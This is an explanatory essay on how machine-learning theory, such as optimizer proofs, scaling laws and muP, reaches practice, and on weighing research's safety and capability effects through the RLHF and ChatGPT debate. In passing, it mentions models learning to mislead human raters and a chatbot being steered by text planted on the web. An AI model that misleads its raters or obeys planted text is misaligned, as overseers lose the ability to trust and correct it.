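# When theoretical research in machine learning makes AI safer or more dangerous

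## What foundational theory is and how it reaches working AI systems

Foundational theory in machine learning is research that produces theorems, bounds, solvable models or general laws about learning rather than working systems. It only indirectly affects safety (the aim of preventing serious harm from AI) and capabilities (what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to). A theorem has no effect on either until someone builds with it or drops a plan because of it, but researchers and funders have to choose topics long before then.

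Recent work on matrix multiplication shows how wide the gap between a theorem and a working system can be. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of what a computer does when it runs or trains a neural network. According to *Compiler-Level Matrix Multiplication Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019), the layers that reduce to matrix products took 94.7 percent of the time a graphics processor spent running one well-known image classifier. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proved that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as $n^{9/4}$, against $n^3$ for the schoolbook method. So far the theorem has not made AI cheaper, even though it concerns the main computation in neural networks. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned half of the result into an explicit algorithm and called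 it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change in practical computing.

A more modest finding did shorten training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made the routine 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the company's main family of models, by 1 percent. The agent also found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, beating a record from 1969, but Google DeepMind did not link that result to any savings in training.

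### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) breaks training down into an architecture (the shape of the formula), data, a task and a learning rule. The task is defined by a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

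Training starts from random weights. At each step the computer works out the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly, and then moves every weight a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above is gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Most large models have used a refinement called AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to its recent gradients.

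Before training a network, developers must choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the network's width and the number of examples per step (the batch size). The total amount of arithmetic in a training run is its compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. At that size nobody can train the model twenty times to see which learning rate works best, and much of the practical demand for theory comes from this problem. Theory has mostly not met that demand. Practitioners found their methods largely by trial and error, and Simon and colleagues, who argue that a "learning mechanics" is on its way, concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

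### What the theorists study

Optimization theory studies how quickly the update rule lowers the loss and how to set the size of its steps. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used this kind of analysis to derive that the best learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of training steps $T$ grows.

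Learning bounds are proven limits on how much data or time a learning method needs, or how much error it makes. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that if 20 percent of the birthdays in a training set appear there exactly once, one should expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

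Scaling analyses fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. In nearly all the studies that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Unlike a bound, which holds wherever its assumptions hold, a scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements, and nobody can yet derive its exponent for realistic models from first principles.

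### What counts as evidence that theory caused an advance

Four questions help test a claim that a theoretical result led to a practical advance. Did the people who built the system cite the result or demonstrably use it? Did the result come before the practice? Did anyone measure the gain against a well-tuned alternative? How much later would the advance have come without the theory? This delay, called the counterfactual speed-up, is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

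Citations are the easiest sign of influence to count, but raw totals are poor evidence that a theory has reached working AI systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) examines three well-known puzzles: double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows; grokking, where a network masters new examples long after it has memorised its training set; and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that would train just as well alone. The papers that introduced them had 7,272 citations by June 2025, but Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the phenomena hardly matter in real applications. They do credit the lottery ticket work with contributing ideas to later methods for compressing and fine-tuning models. Such influence is real but very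 hard to date or measure. One citation from the team that trained a model, given to explain a specific design choice, is far better evidence than a thousand from other theorists.

### Five routes from result to system

Theory reaches working systems most directly when a result supplies an algorithm. Simon and colleagues count several recent optimizers, including Muon, as examples. Such an algorithm should be compared with a carefully tuned rival at equal compute. Even if it performs better, the theory may not explain why, since a theoretical idea can inspire a method that works for other reasons. Simon and colleagues still list as an open problem why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on large language models. Pass's algorithm, by contrast, has a complete theory but would not be worth running in practice.

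Other results supply a setting or a budget rule. The clearest case is *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which grew out of earlier mathematics about infinitely wide networks. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider; in one test it changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. A toy problem shows how to fix this. Suppose we add $n$ independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, multiply the sum by a constant $c$, and look for the $c$ that gives the best result on some fixed measure. The best $c$ shrinks as $n$ grows, because the spread of the sum grows as $\sqrt{n}$. If we instead write $c = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$, the best $\alpha$ approaches a fixed value by the central limit theorem, so a value found for a modest $n$ also works for an enormous one. The theory of wide networks gives the corresponding rescaling for each layer's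 starting weights and learning rate, so a developer can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

"Tensor Programs V" tuned a model of 40 million weights, copied the settings to one of 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. This example does well on the tests above because the mathematics came first, its users built directly on it, and they measured the gain. Progress would probably have been delayed more than trivially without it, since practitioners had long guessed large-model settings from small models, with hit-or-miss results. The pattern is similar for rules about budgeting compute. Developers use fitted scaling laws to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data, and the evidence that this helps is a better model for the same compute.

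A result can also rule something out and so redirect effort. OpenAI's work on matrices did this within mathematics, where nobody need look any longer for a method with exponent 2. Kalai and colleagues tried to do it for hallucination, the habit language models have of stating falsehoods with confidence. Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no question. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Any language model can now serve as a checker: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

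$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{check}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{check}}$ is the checker's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. For birthdays that never appeared in the data the checker can only guess, so its error rate is near one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and the bound comes out close to 1.

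The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors, so clean data alone would not cure the problem. Falsehoods are still not inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always answers "I don't know" tells none. Kalai and colleagues therefore examined the tests on which developers compete. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing tends to raise a model's score. They urged the field to change how it scores its main benchmarks, and argued that adding more specialised hallucination tests would not be enough.

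Evidence for this route would be a change of course that cites the result as a reason, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a candidate. It appeared two months later and introduced a benchmark that takes off a point for every wrong answer, citing Kalai and colleagues for the diagnosis. The scoring changed the ranking. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the most questions right, 39 percent, but Claude 4.1 Opus came top with 36 percent because it guessed less. However, Jackson and colleagues took their scoring formula from a 2024 proposal by other researchers, and they built a new test, whereas Kalai and colleagues had asked for old ones to be rescored. The benchmark might well have appeared at about the same time without the theorem, which seems to have sharpened the argument for a change already under way.

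Theory often explains a practice that developers already use. For example, developers change the learning rate during training according to a schedule, and Schaipp and colleagues note that the popular schedules came almost entirely from experiment. They found that a bound for a far simpler problem, with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, closely matches the loss curves of real language models, including the sudden drop when the learning rate begins its final descent. This agreement still needs explaining, because the losses of real networks are not convex and the real runs used AdamW, while the bound covers plain stochastic gradient descent.

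An explanation like this may change nothing. Developers were already using the schedule and still do, so theory can't be credited with its use. Theory can be credited when the explanation yields a new instruction. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to reset the learning rate when extending a training run, and got noticeably better models at 124 and 210 million weights, though these are far smaller than commercial systems. Theory also led to a new instruction about batch size. Practitioners had a rule of thumb that doubling the batch size means doubling the learning rate. Theorists explained it by treating training as a random process in continuous time. In 2022 others extended the explanation to optimizers like Adam, for which it implies that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

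Theory can also make behaviour predictable enough to plan around or to regulate. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is compute, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve's prediction of GPT-4's final loss was highly accurate. This is good evidence because OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began and used no partial results. Before training finished, OpenAI also forecast success rates on programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. These forecasts were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Some abilities were hard to forecast. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse.

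OpenAI called such forecasts important for safety. It also said that extensive tuning is not feasible for a model that large, so the same predictability helped it build the model. Simon and colleagues add that it is difficult for governments to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. To credit theory with a safety benefit here, one would want to see both an accurate forecast and a decision that depended on it, such as postponing a release or setting a legal threshold.

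### Label, purpose and effect

People who argue about whether theory is dangerous often confuse a paper's label, its authors' purpose and its effects, which often don't match. The early *Tensor Programs* papers were labeled pure theory, and a reader judging by that label would have thought them harmless or useless. *Tensor Programs V* later turned them into a recipe that reduced the compute needed to tune large models. The matrix multiplication theorem concerns the central operation of all AI training but has so far had no effect on it.

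Kalai and colleagues aimed to improve safety by making systems more trustworthy. A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong is also a better product, and Jackson and colleagues offer their index partly as a guide for customers choosing a model. Achieving the safety aim would therefore also raise commercial value, regardless of intent.

A paper's label, purpose and effect are judged from different evidence. Its title and venue are enough to establish the label. Its introduction is a fair guide to purpose, though researchers describe their motives with reviewers and funders in mind. Its effect shows only in what builders later did. Anyone who aims at differential progress, which means advancing risk-reducing knowledge ahead of risk-increasing knowledge, cares about effect but can judge only by label and purpose when choosing a topic.

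## Weighing a result's effect on safety against its effect on capabilities

Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea of differential progress in *Existential Risks*. He argued that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers could build it, but that they can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. He considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it.

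In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth promoting. He thought it should come before nanotechnology because it could help build defences against self-replicating nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders whether the list reflected what people feared at the time. He has also heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Even a missile shield is ambiguous, since a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Nielsen concludes that independent evaluators should regularly reassess such labels.

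Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), adding in a passage that *Differential technological development* quotes that it matters who develops a technology and in what context, and that funders can influence both. By then, others had extended the principle from technologies to ideas. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) recommended advancing philosophical sophistication and social institutions alongside safety-focused research on AI. A theorem is knowledge rather than a device, so the wider principle fits it better than the original does.

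### Two conditions, and how far a theorem meets them

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into a proposal for governing innovation. They modeled it on climate policy, which deliberately advances low-emission technologies. In their online summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* (2022), they distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies limit its harm without modifying it, and substitutes offer similar benefits at lower risk. They present this framework as one way to generate policy options, which still need a broader assessment.

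The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), renames the idea but keeps two conditions for using it. People must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and to change when technologies arrive relative to each other. Sandbrink et al find that both are sometimes possible.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a general problem that the historian David Collingridge made famous: the conditions that let a society know a technology's risks often conflict with the conditions that let it control them. With a theorem about learning, knowledge and control tend to come at different times. Before publication, the theorem's author controls the timing, at least until somebody else finds the same result, but often has little idea of the effects. By the time the practical use of the early *Tensor Programs* papers was clear, nobody could withdraw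 the mathematics.

The conflict is only partial. Some theorems have a fairly obvious use. A result about setting the learning rate, for example, will help with training models if it helps with anything. Funders can also affect timing after publication by paying for a known theorem's safety applications before anyone has developed its other applications. Sandbrink and colleagues similarly argue that their approach can still help late in the spread of some harmful technologies.

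### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model makes the comparison explicit. It is a simplification, and it leaves out several things that turn out to matter. Define the safety margin as the number of months between the date when adequate safety methods are ready and the date when dangerous capability arrives. A positive margin means that safety comes first. If people use a new result for safety, adequate safety arrives $s$ months earlier. If people use it for capabilities, dangerous capability arrives $c$ months earlier. With $p_s$ and $p_c$ as the chances of each kind of use, the expected change in the margin is

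$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta M] = p_s\,s - p_c\,c$$

Both $s$ and $c$ are counterfactual speed-ups, so neither can be longer than the time until others would have found the result. If a theorem would save safety researchers a year of work, but a rival group would have proved it two months later, then $s$ is at most two months.

A theorem with $s = 2$, $p_s = 0.1$, $c = 0.5$ and $p_c = 0.3$ would do four times as much for safety as for capabilities if people used it for both, but they are three times as likely to use it for capabilities. The safety term is 0.2 months and the capabilities term is 0.15, so the margin grows by 0.05 months, or about a day and a half. If $p_c$ is 0.5 instead, the capabilities term is 0.25 and the margin shrinks by 0.05 months. The margin grows only if $p_c$ is below 0.4, and when a theorem is new, probably no one can tell a 30 percent chance of uptake from a 50 percent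 chance.

The sign can easily be wrong because it depends on the difference between two products of guesses. Suppose each of the four numbers is a best guess that is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, with independent errors (each with a standard deviation of $\ln 2$ on a logarithmic scale). In the first version of the example, the probability that the theorem widens the margin is then only about 58 percent. For that probability to reach 95 percent, the safety term would have to be about ten times as large as the capabilities term. The model therefore gives a reliable sign only when one term is much larger than the other.

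It also counts all months as equally valuable and leaves out the possibility that better AI systems make safety research more productive. Both issues are central to the best-documented dispute of this kind.

### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to give answers that people rate highly. It is a practical method rather than a theorem, but the debate about it involves every quantity in the model for weighing safety against capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI began developing RLHF in 2017, some of them to make AI safer. It was later used to train ChatGPT, which launched in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later, according to UBS analysts.

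Paul Christiano, who had led some of the early work, defended it soon afterwards with two claims about $s$. He argued that researchers need a basic method before they can study how it fails, for instance when a model learns to mislead the people rating it. He also argued that more ambitious proposals build on this method, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

His claims about $c$ drew more attention. Conjecture, an AI safety company, quotes the main ones in its reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Christiano expected the capabilities gains from safety research to be "a small part of total progress", because few people do such research, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and adding people to a busy field brings diminishing returns. He also thought that others would have had more and more reason to develop RLHF, and that avoiding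 it would have created an overhang, meaning capability that existing models had but nobody had yet drawn out.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Another estimate on this side of the debate put the harm that safety work in general does by advancing capabilities at 1 to 10 percent of its value, probably near the bottom of that range. On that view, refusing to work on risky topics sacrifices a lot of useful research. Avoiding 30 percent of all safety topics would reduce output by more than 30 percent, since everyone would crowd into the remaining ones.

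### Was ChatGPT worth $10 billion of capabilities research?

Critics thought these numbers were far too low. One estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, reasoning that it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for some time without having a comparable effect.

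Christiano disagreed about the cause. He thought RLHF was only modestly better than supervised tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and let the public talk directly to a language model, when most people had not noticed how much these models had improved. The underlying model was also considerably better than the original GPT-3. He argued that without ChatGPT, people would have noticed the improvement anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

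Within weeks, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that became notorious for hostile conversations. The critic took it to be an example of what companies could achieve without RLHF, and judged it commercially unviable. If so, RLHF had made the difference in whether a chatbot was commercially viable. But outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained the system. Others pointed out that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests poor training. The system also searched the web, so users could try to steer it by planting text there. Because of these other differences, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of RLHF alone.

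Christiano and the critic disagreed less about money than it first appeared. Using a broad definition of AI investment, the critic put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the critic expected the new money to go more directly towards general-purpose AI than most investment does, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

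These figures can go into the margin model, with $p_c = 1$ because companies did adopt RLHF. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, the critic's estimate gives a $c$ of four to eight weeks. Christiano's guess about his own early work gives a few days, though it covers a different period and a somewhat different set of projects. RLHF would have to bring adequate safety forward by more than the true value of $c$. Neither side estimated how far it would do so and the benefit remained a list of reasons, so even full agreement about ChatGPT's effect would not have settled whether RLHF was worth it.

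### The argument that others would have done it

If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, then $c$ is small. One objection is that $s$ must then be small too, so the work was neutral if others would have done it and harmful if they wouldn't. Christiano replied that most of science consists of making things happen sooner, and that a few months' head start on the next safety problem is worth having. This reply is correct but incomplete. The likelihood that others would soon have developed RLHF limits both $s$ and $c$, which makes the net effect smaller without determining whether it is good or bad. But it may not limit them equally, because companies had commercial reasons to develop RLHF as a product and much weaker reasons to study how it might fail.

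Conjecture disputed the premise that such ideas would have been developed anyway. It argued that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the leading edge of machine learning and they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might have gone unused for a long time. Conjecture accepted that RLHF might have been developed eventually, but warned against assuming this of ideas in general.

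Conjecture then argued that even a small head start does great damage because progress compounds, and drew an exponential curve on which a slight early increase leads to a much earlier catastrophe. Here the mathematics is against it. Suppose capability grows as $C(t) = C_0 e^{kt}$, and a discovery suddenly multiplies it by $1 + \varepsilon$. Every later level of capability then arrives earlier by

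$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k}$$

no matter how early the discovery came. If capability doubles every year, a 5 percent jump brings each later milestone forward by about 26 days. Ten years of compounding leave it at 26 days.

Readers made this point in the public discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. One noted that the "small" increase on the graph was as large as all the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. Conjecture answered that the graph was only a reminder that effects compound, and gave the example of an extra $2 billion of investment, which at 20 percent annual growth becomes much more than $2 billion in ten years. The investment would grow to about $12 billion. But this example measures how much higher the curve is, while the safety margin depends on how much earlier the curve reaches a given height.

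The same result holds for any process whose speed depends only on the level it has reached, because a jump saves exactly the time it would have taken to cover the same ground. If other things affect the speed, the head start can change. It shrinks if progress also depends on something the jump doesn't speed up, such as the construction of chip factories. It grows if the jump speeds up the whole field, for example by bringing in new companies. The worry about Google and Microsoft is of this last kind, and it is a much better argument than compounding.

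Conjecture also objected that if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano did, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up". This is a problem for the model. Suppose two safety-minded groups can both find a result, and each knows that if it held back, the other would find it a month later. Each correctly sets its $c$ at one month. Yet if both held back, the result might not appear for two years. This joint effect is left out when each group treats the other's choice as fixed, even though the other group may be making the same calculation and be open to the same arguments.

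Christiano argued that others would have done the work on RLHF, and pointed to John Schulman of OpenAI, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. A critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully for stopping. The critic also discounted Anthropic's use of RLHF as evidence, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Better evidence would have been a team at another company that had set out to build RLHF with no connection to the people whose influence was in question.

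### The overhang argument

Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then more abrupt once people realised what existing models could do. He later gave a numerical example in which a discovery makes today's AI look a year more advanced. Powerful AI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because hardware, investment and the training of new researchers all take time. The world loses a year of the early period, when AI is weak, and gains half a year of the later period, when it is close to being dangerous. If a month of the later period is worth twice as much for safety as a month of the early period, the gain and the loss cancel out.

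Under the margin model, the same discovery would be a plain loss, with $c$ equal to six months. The disagreement comes entirely from the relative value of early and late months. If a late month were worth three early ones, the discovery would be beneficial, but if they were worth the same, the loss would be the full six months. Christiano believed that safety research becomes far more useful when researchers can work with systems close to the dangerous ones. This seems plausible for RLHF, since nobody could study how models mislead human raters until raters were training models. He still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, and used the overhang argument only to say that the harm was smaller than it looked.

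Conjecture replied that removing an overhang can't be separated from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Conjecture said that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon had known the technique for years before it spread. Once it was public, companies trained models to use it. Conjecture thought the delay had slowed progress drastically and that announcing the technique earlier would have been a mistake. Christiano disagreed. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, that laboratories had often discussed it, and that the delay had made almost no difference.

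A more careful objection in the same discussion was that removing an overhang is clearly good only if the overhang would almost certainly disappear anyway and removing it early has no effect on what happens afterwards. The second condition is very hard to meet, because impressive demonstrations attract money and give people more time to build on what they have seen. At the extreme, if an overhang were the only thing preventing dangerous AI, removing it would obviously be bad. ChatGPT seems to fail the second condition fairly clearly, since both sides agreed that it had increased investment, though not on how much.

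### Who has to make the case

Given this much uncertainty, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Conjecture put it on anyone who advances capabilities in the name of alignment, and demanded an "overwhelming" case. Its first reason was that capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it whether or not those arguments are true. Its second was that a single group can go ahead without anyone's agreement, so the most optimistic group ends up deciding for everyone.

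A researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind doubted that people in that field had these incentives. Many of them feel uneasy about contributing to a danger they take seriously, and their peers approve of safety work and disapprove of capabilities work. This may bias them towards too much caution.

The two sides agreed on more than their first exchange suggested. Conjecture explained that it was mainly concerned about people who deliberately accelerate AI and justify this as helping alignment. Christiano agreed that this mattered far more than the side effects of safety research. He thought OpenAI was probably bad for humanity's prospects on balance, and that Anthropic's work was probably good on balance, though he was uneasy about it. A theorist whose safety result might also help someone train models faster is therefore not Conjecture's main concern, though Conjecture said it worried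 about such side effects too.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He thinks the main danger is that very capable AI would make it much easier to create weapons such as engineered viruses. Aligning one company's system doesn't stop someone else from building a system without safeguards, and the techniques that make a model safe also help others to build less safe ones. If he is right, the safety term $s$ is small even for alignment work that fully achieves its aims. A reader who thinks the main danger is that developers will lose control of their own systems will put $s$ much higher for the same result.

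### Judging research by its properties instead

The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejects sorting research into alignment and capabilities by its impact. Major discoveries often connect distant subjects in ways that become clear only as the work proceeds. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to have many uses too. RLHF made models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks, and methods for catching AI errors can also provide better training data.

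Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is extremely hard tend to see most existing work as useless or harmful. Ngo argues that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters for advanced AI, because it improves performance on narrow tasks. This makes it misleading to compare the numbers of "capabilities researchers" and "alignment researchers".

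Ngo suggests looking at two properties of the research. He favours work that concentrates on the worst things a model might do, whereas most machine learning concentrates on average performance. He also favours work that aims to understand how models think over work that only describes or improves their behaviour. He would call research with both properties alignment research, and engineering for better average performance capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. These properties do not favour theory as such. Ngo expects most scientific work on optimizers to lead mainly to better optimizers, and places it nearer the capabilities end than theoretical work on the foundations of intelligent agents.

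A researcher can check these properties before starting a project, which is a great advantage over guessing at months and probabilities. But the properties are useful only if work that has them does more for safety than for capabilities, and researchers still have to guess whether it does. One of Ngo's own examples is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the foundations of agents for the sake of safety. By Ngo's criteria, its work is about as close to pure alignment research as theory gets, yet the institute kept some of it secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

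## Optimization theory and the training of large models

Optimization theory has influenced practice for longer than most other machine learning theory, so it is a good place to see what theorems contribute. For about a decade, developers have trained most large language models with the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, and Adam descends from an algorithm that three researchers derived from a proof. Maximal update parametrization (muP) and Muon are newer methods that also have theoretical roots. muP is the recipe in *Tensor Programs V* for copying settings from small models to large ones, and Muon is an optimizer that several Chinese developers have adopted.

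### From a regret bound to Adam

*Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011) starts from a practical problem. In text, most words are rare, but a rare word is often more informative than a common one. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, so the rate is no higher for a word that has appeared twice than for one that has appeared hundreds of times.

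They treated learning as a repeated game. In round $t$ the learner picks weights $x_t$, then receives a loss function $f_t$ and pays $f_t(x_t)$. For a neural network, $f_t$ is the loss on the $t$-th batch of training examples. After $T$ rounds the learner's regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single best fixed set of weights, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

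Earlier proofs had bounded the regret of gradient descent by two terms. One depends on how far the starting weights are from the best ones, and the other adds up the squared gradients. Suppose each weight $i$ has its own scale $s_i$, and the learner divides that weight's steps by its scale. With $g_{t,i}$ as the gradient for weight $i$ in round $t$, the second term becomes proportional to

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,i}^2$$

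Large scales shrink this term but inflate the first, so suppose that the scales must add up to a fixed total. The best choice is then to make each $s_i$ proportional to the square root of $\sum_t g_{t,i}^2$. Nobody knows these sums until training is over, so the algorithm, AdaGrad, uses the running total:

$$x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} - \eta\,\frac{g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau \le t} g_{\tau,i}^2}}$$

Duchi and colleagues proved that AdaGrad does about as well as if the best scale for each feature were known in advance. They describe the square root in its update rule, which a similar 2009 method called AROW lacked, as a consequence of their formal analysis. The gain over gradient descent can be large when most features are rare. In one of their examples, the bound on AdaGrad's excess loss grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for gradient descent grows with its square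 root. For a million features, that is about 14 against 1,000, leaving out constants.

There is therefore a strong case that AdaGrad is a product of theory. But the paper probably didn't speed up the field much, because Brendan McMahan and Matthew Streeter independently developed much the same method in 2010.

AdaGrad's running total can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking, and on neural networks they shrink too fast. In 2012 Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton replaced the total with a moving average that gradually forgets old gradients. They called the result RMSProp and never published it as a paper. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out to combine the strengths of AdaGrad and RMSProp. Adam keeps one moving average of the gradient and another of its square:

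$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The recommended settings were $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the step unchanged, so the step is roughly $\alpha$ or smaller on any problem, which makes $\alpha$ fairly easy to choose. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from this update.

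Kingma and Ba cited AdaGrad as a direct ancestor of Adam and showed that Adam turns into AdaGrad at extreme settings. The dates and the citation both support a causal link from AdaGrad to Adam. But theory supplied only part of Adam's design, because the moving averages came from people trying to make neural networks train better.

### A wrong proof and a neglected repair

Adam also came with a theorem that its average regret on convex losses falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that their analysis did not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The theorem was also false, and its proof wrongly assumed that the effective learning rate of each weight never rises. That is true of AdaGrad, which keeps a running total of squared gradients that never falls. Adam instead keeps an average that gives less weight to older gradients, so the average can fall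 and the effective learning rate can rise.

The mistake stood until 2018, when *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) first appeared and gave a counterexample. It has a single weight $x$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $3x$ in every third round and $-x$ in the other two. Over three rounds the losses add up to $x$, so the best choice is $x = -1$. Gradient descent gets there because it moves three units down for every two units up.

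With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, Adam instead ends up at $x = 1$, the worst point available. The large gradient immediately raises Adam's running average of squared gradients, so Adam divides that gradient by nearly its own size, and a step of 3 becomes about 1.05. The average mostly fades over the next two rounds, when the steps the other way are about 0.76 and 0.97. Adam therefore moves 1.73 units in the wrong direction for every 1.05 in the right one.

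Reddi and colleagues also proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest average so far, $\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t)$, so the effective learning rate can no longer rise. The AMSGrad proof had a gap too, because it treated hyperparameters as equal when they were not. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) identified the gap and supplied a new proof.

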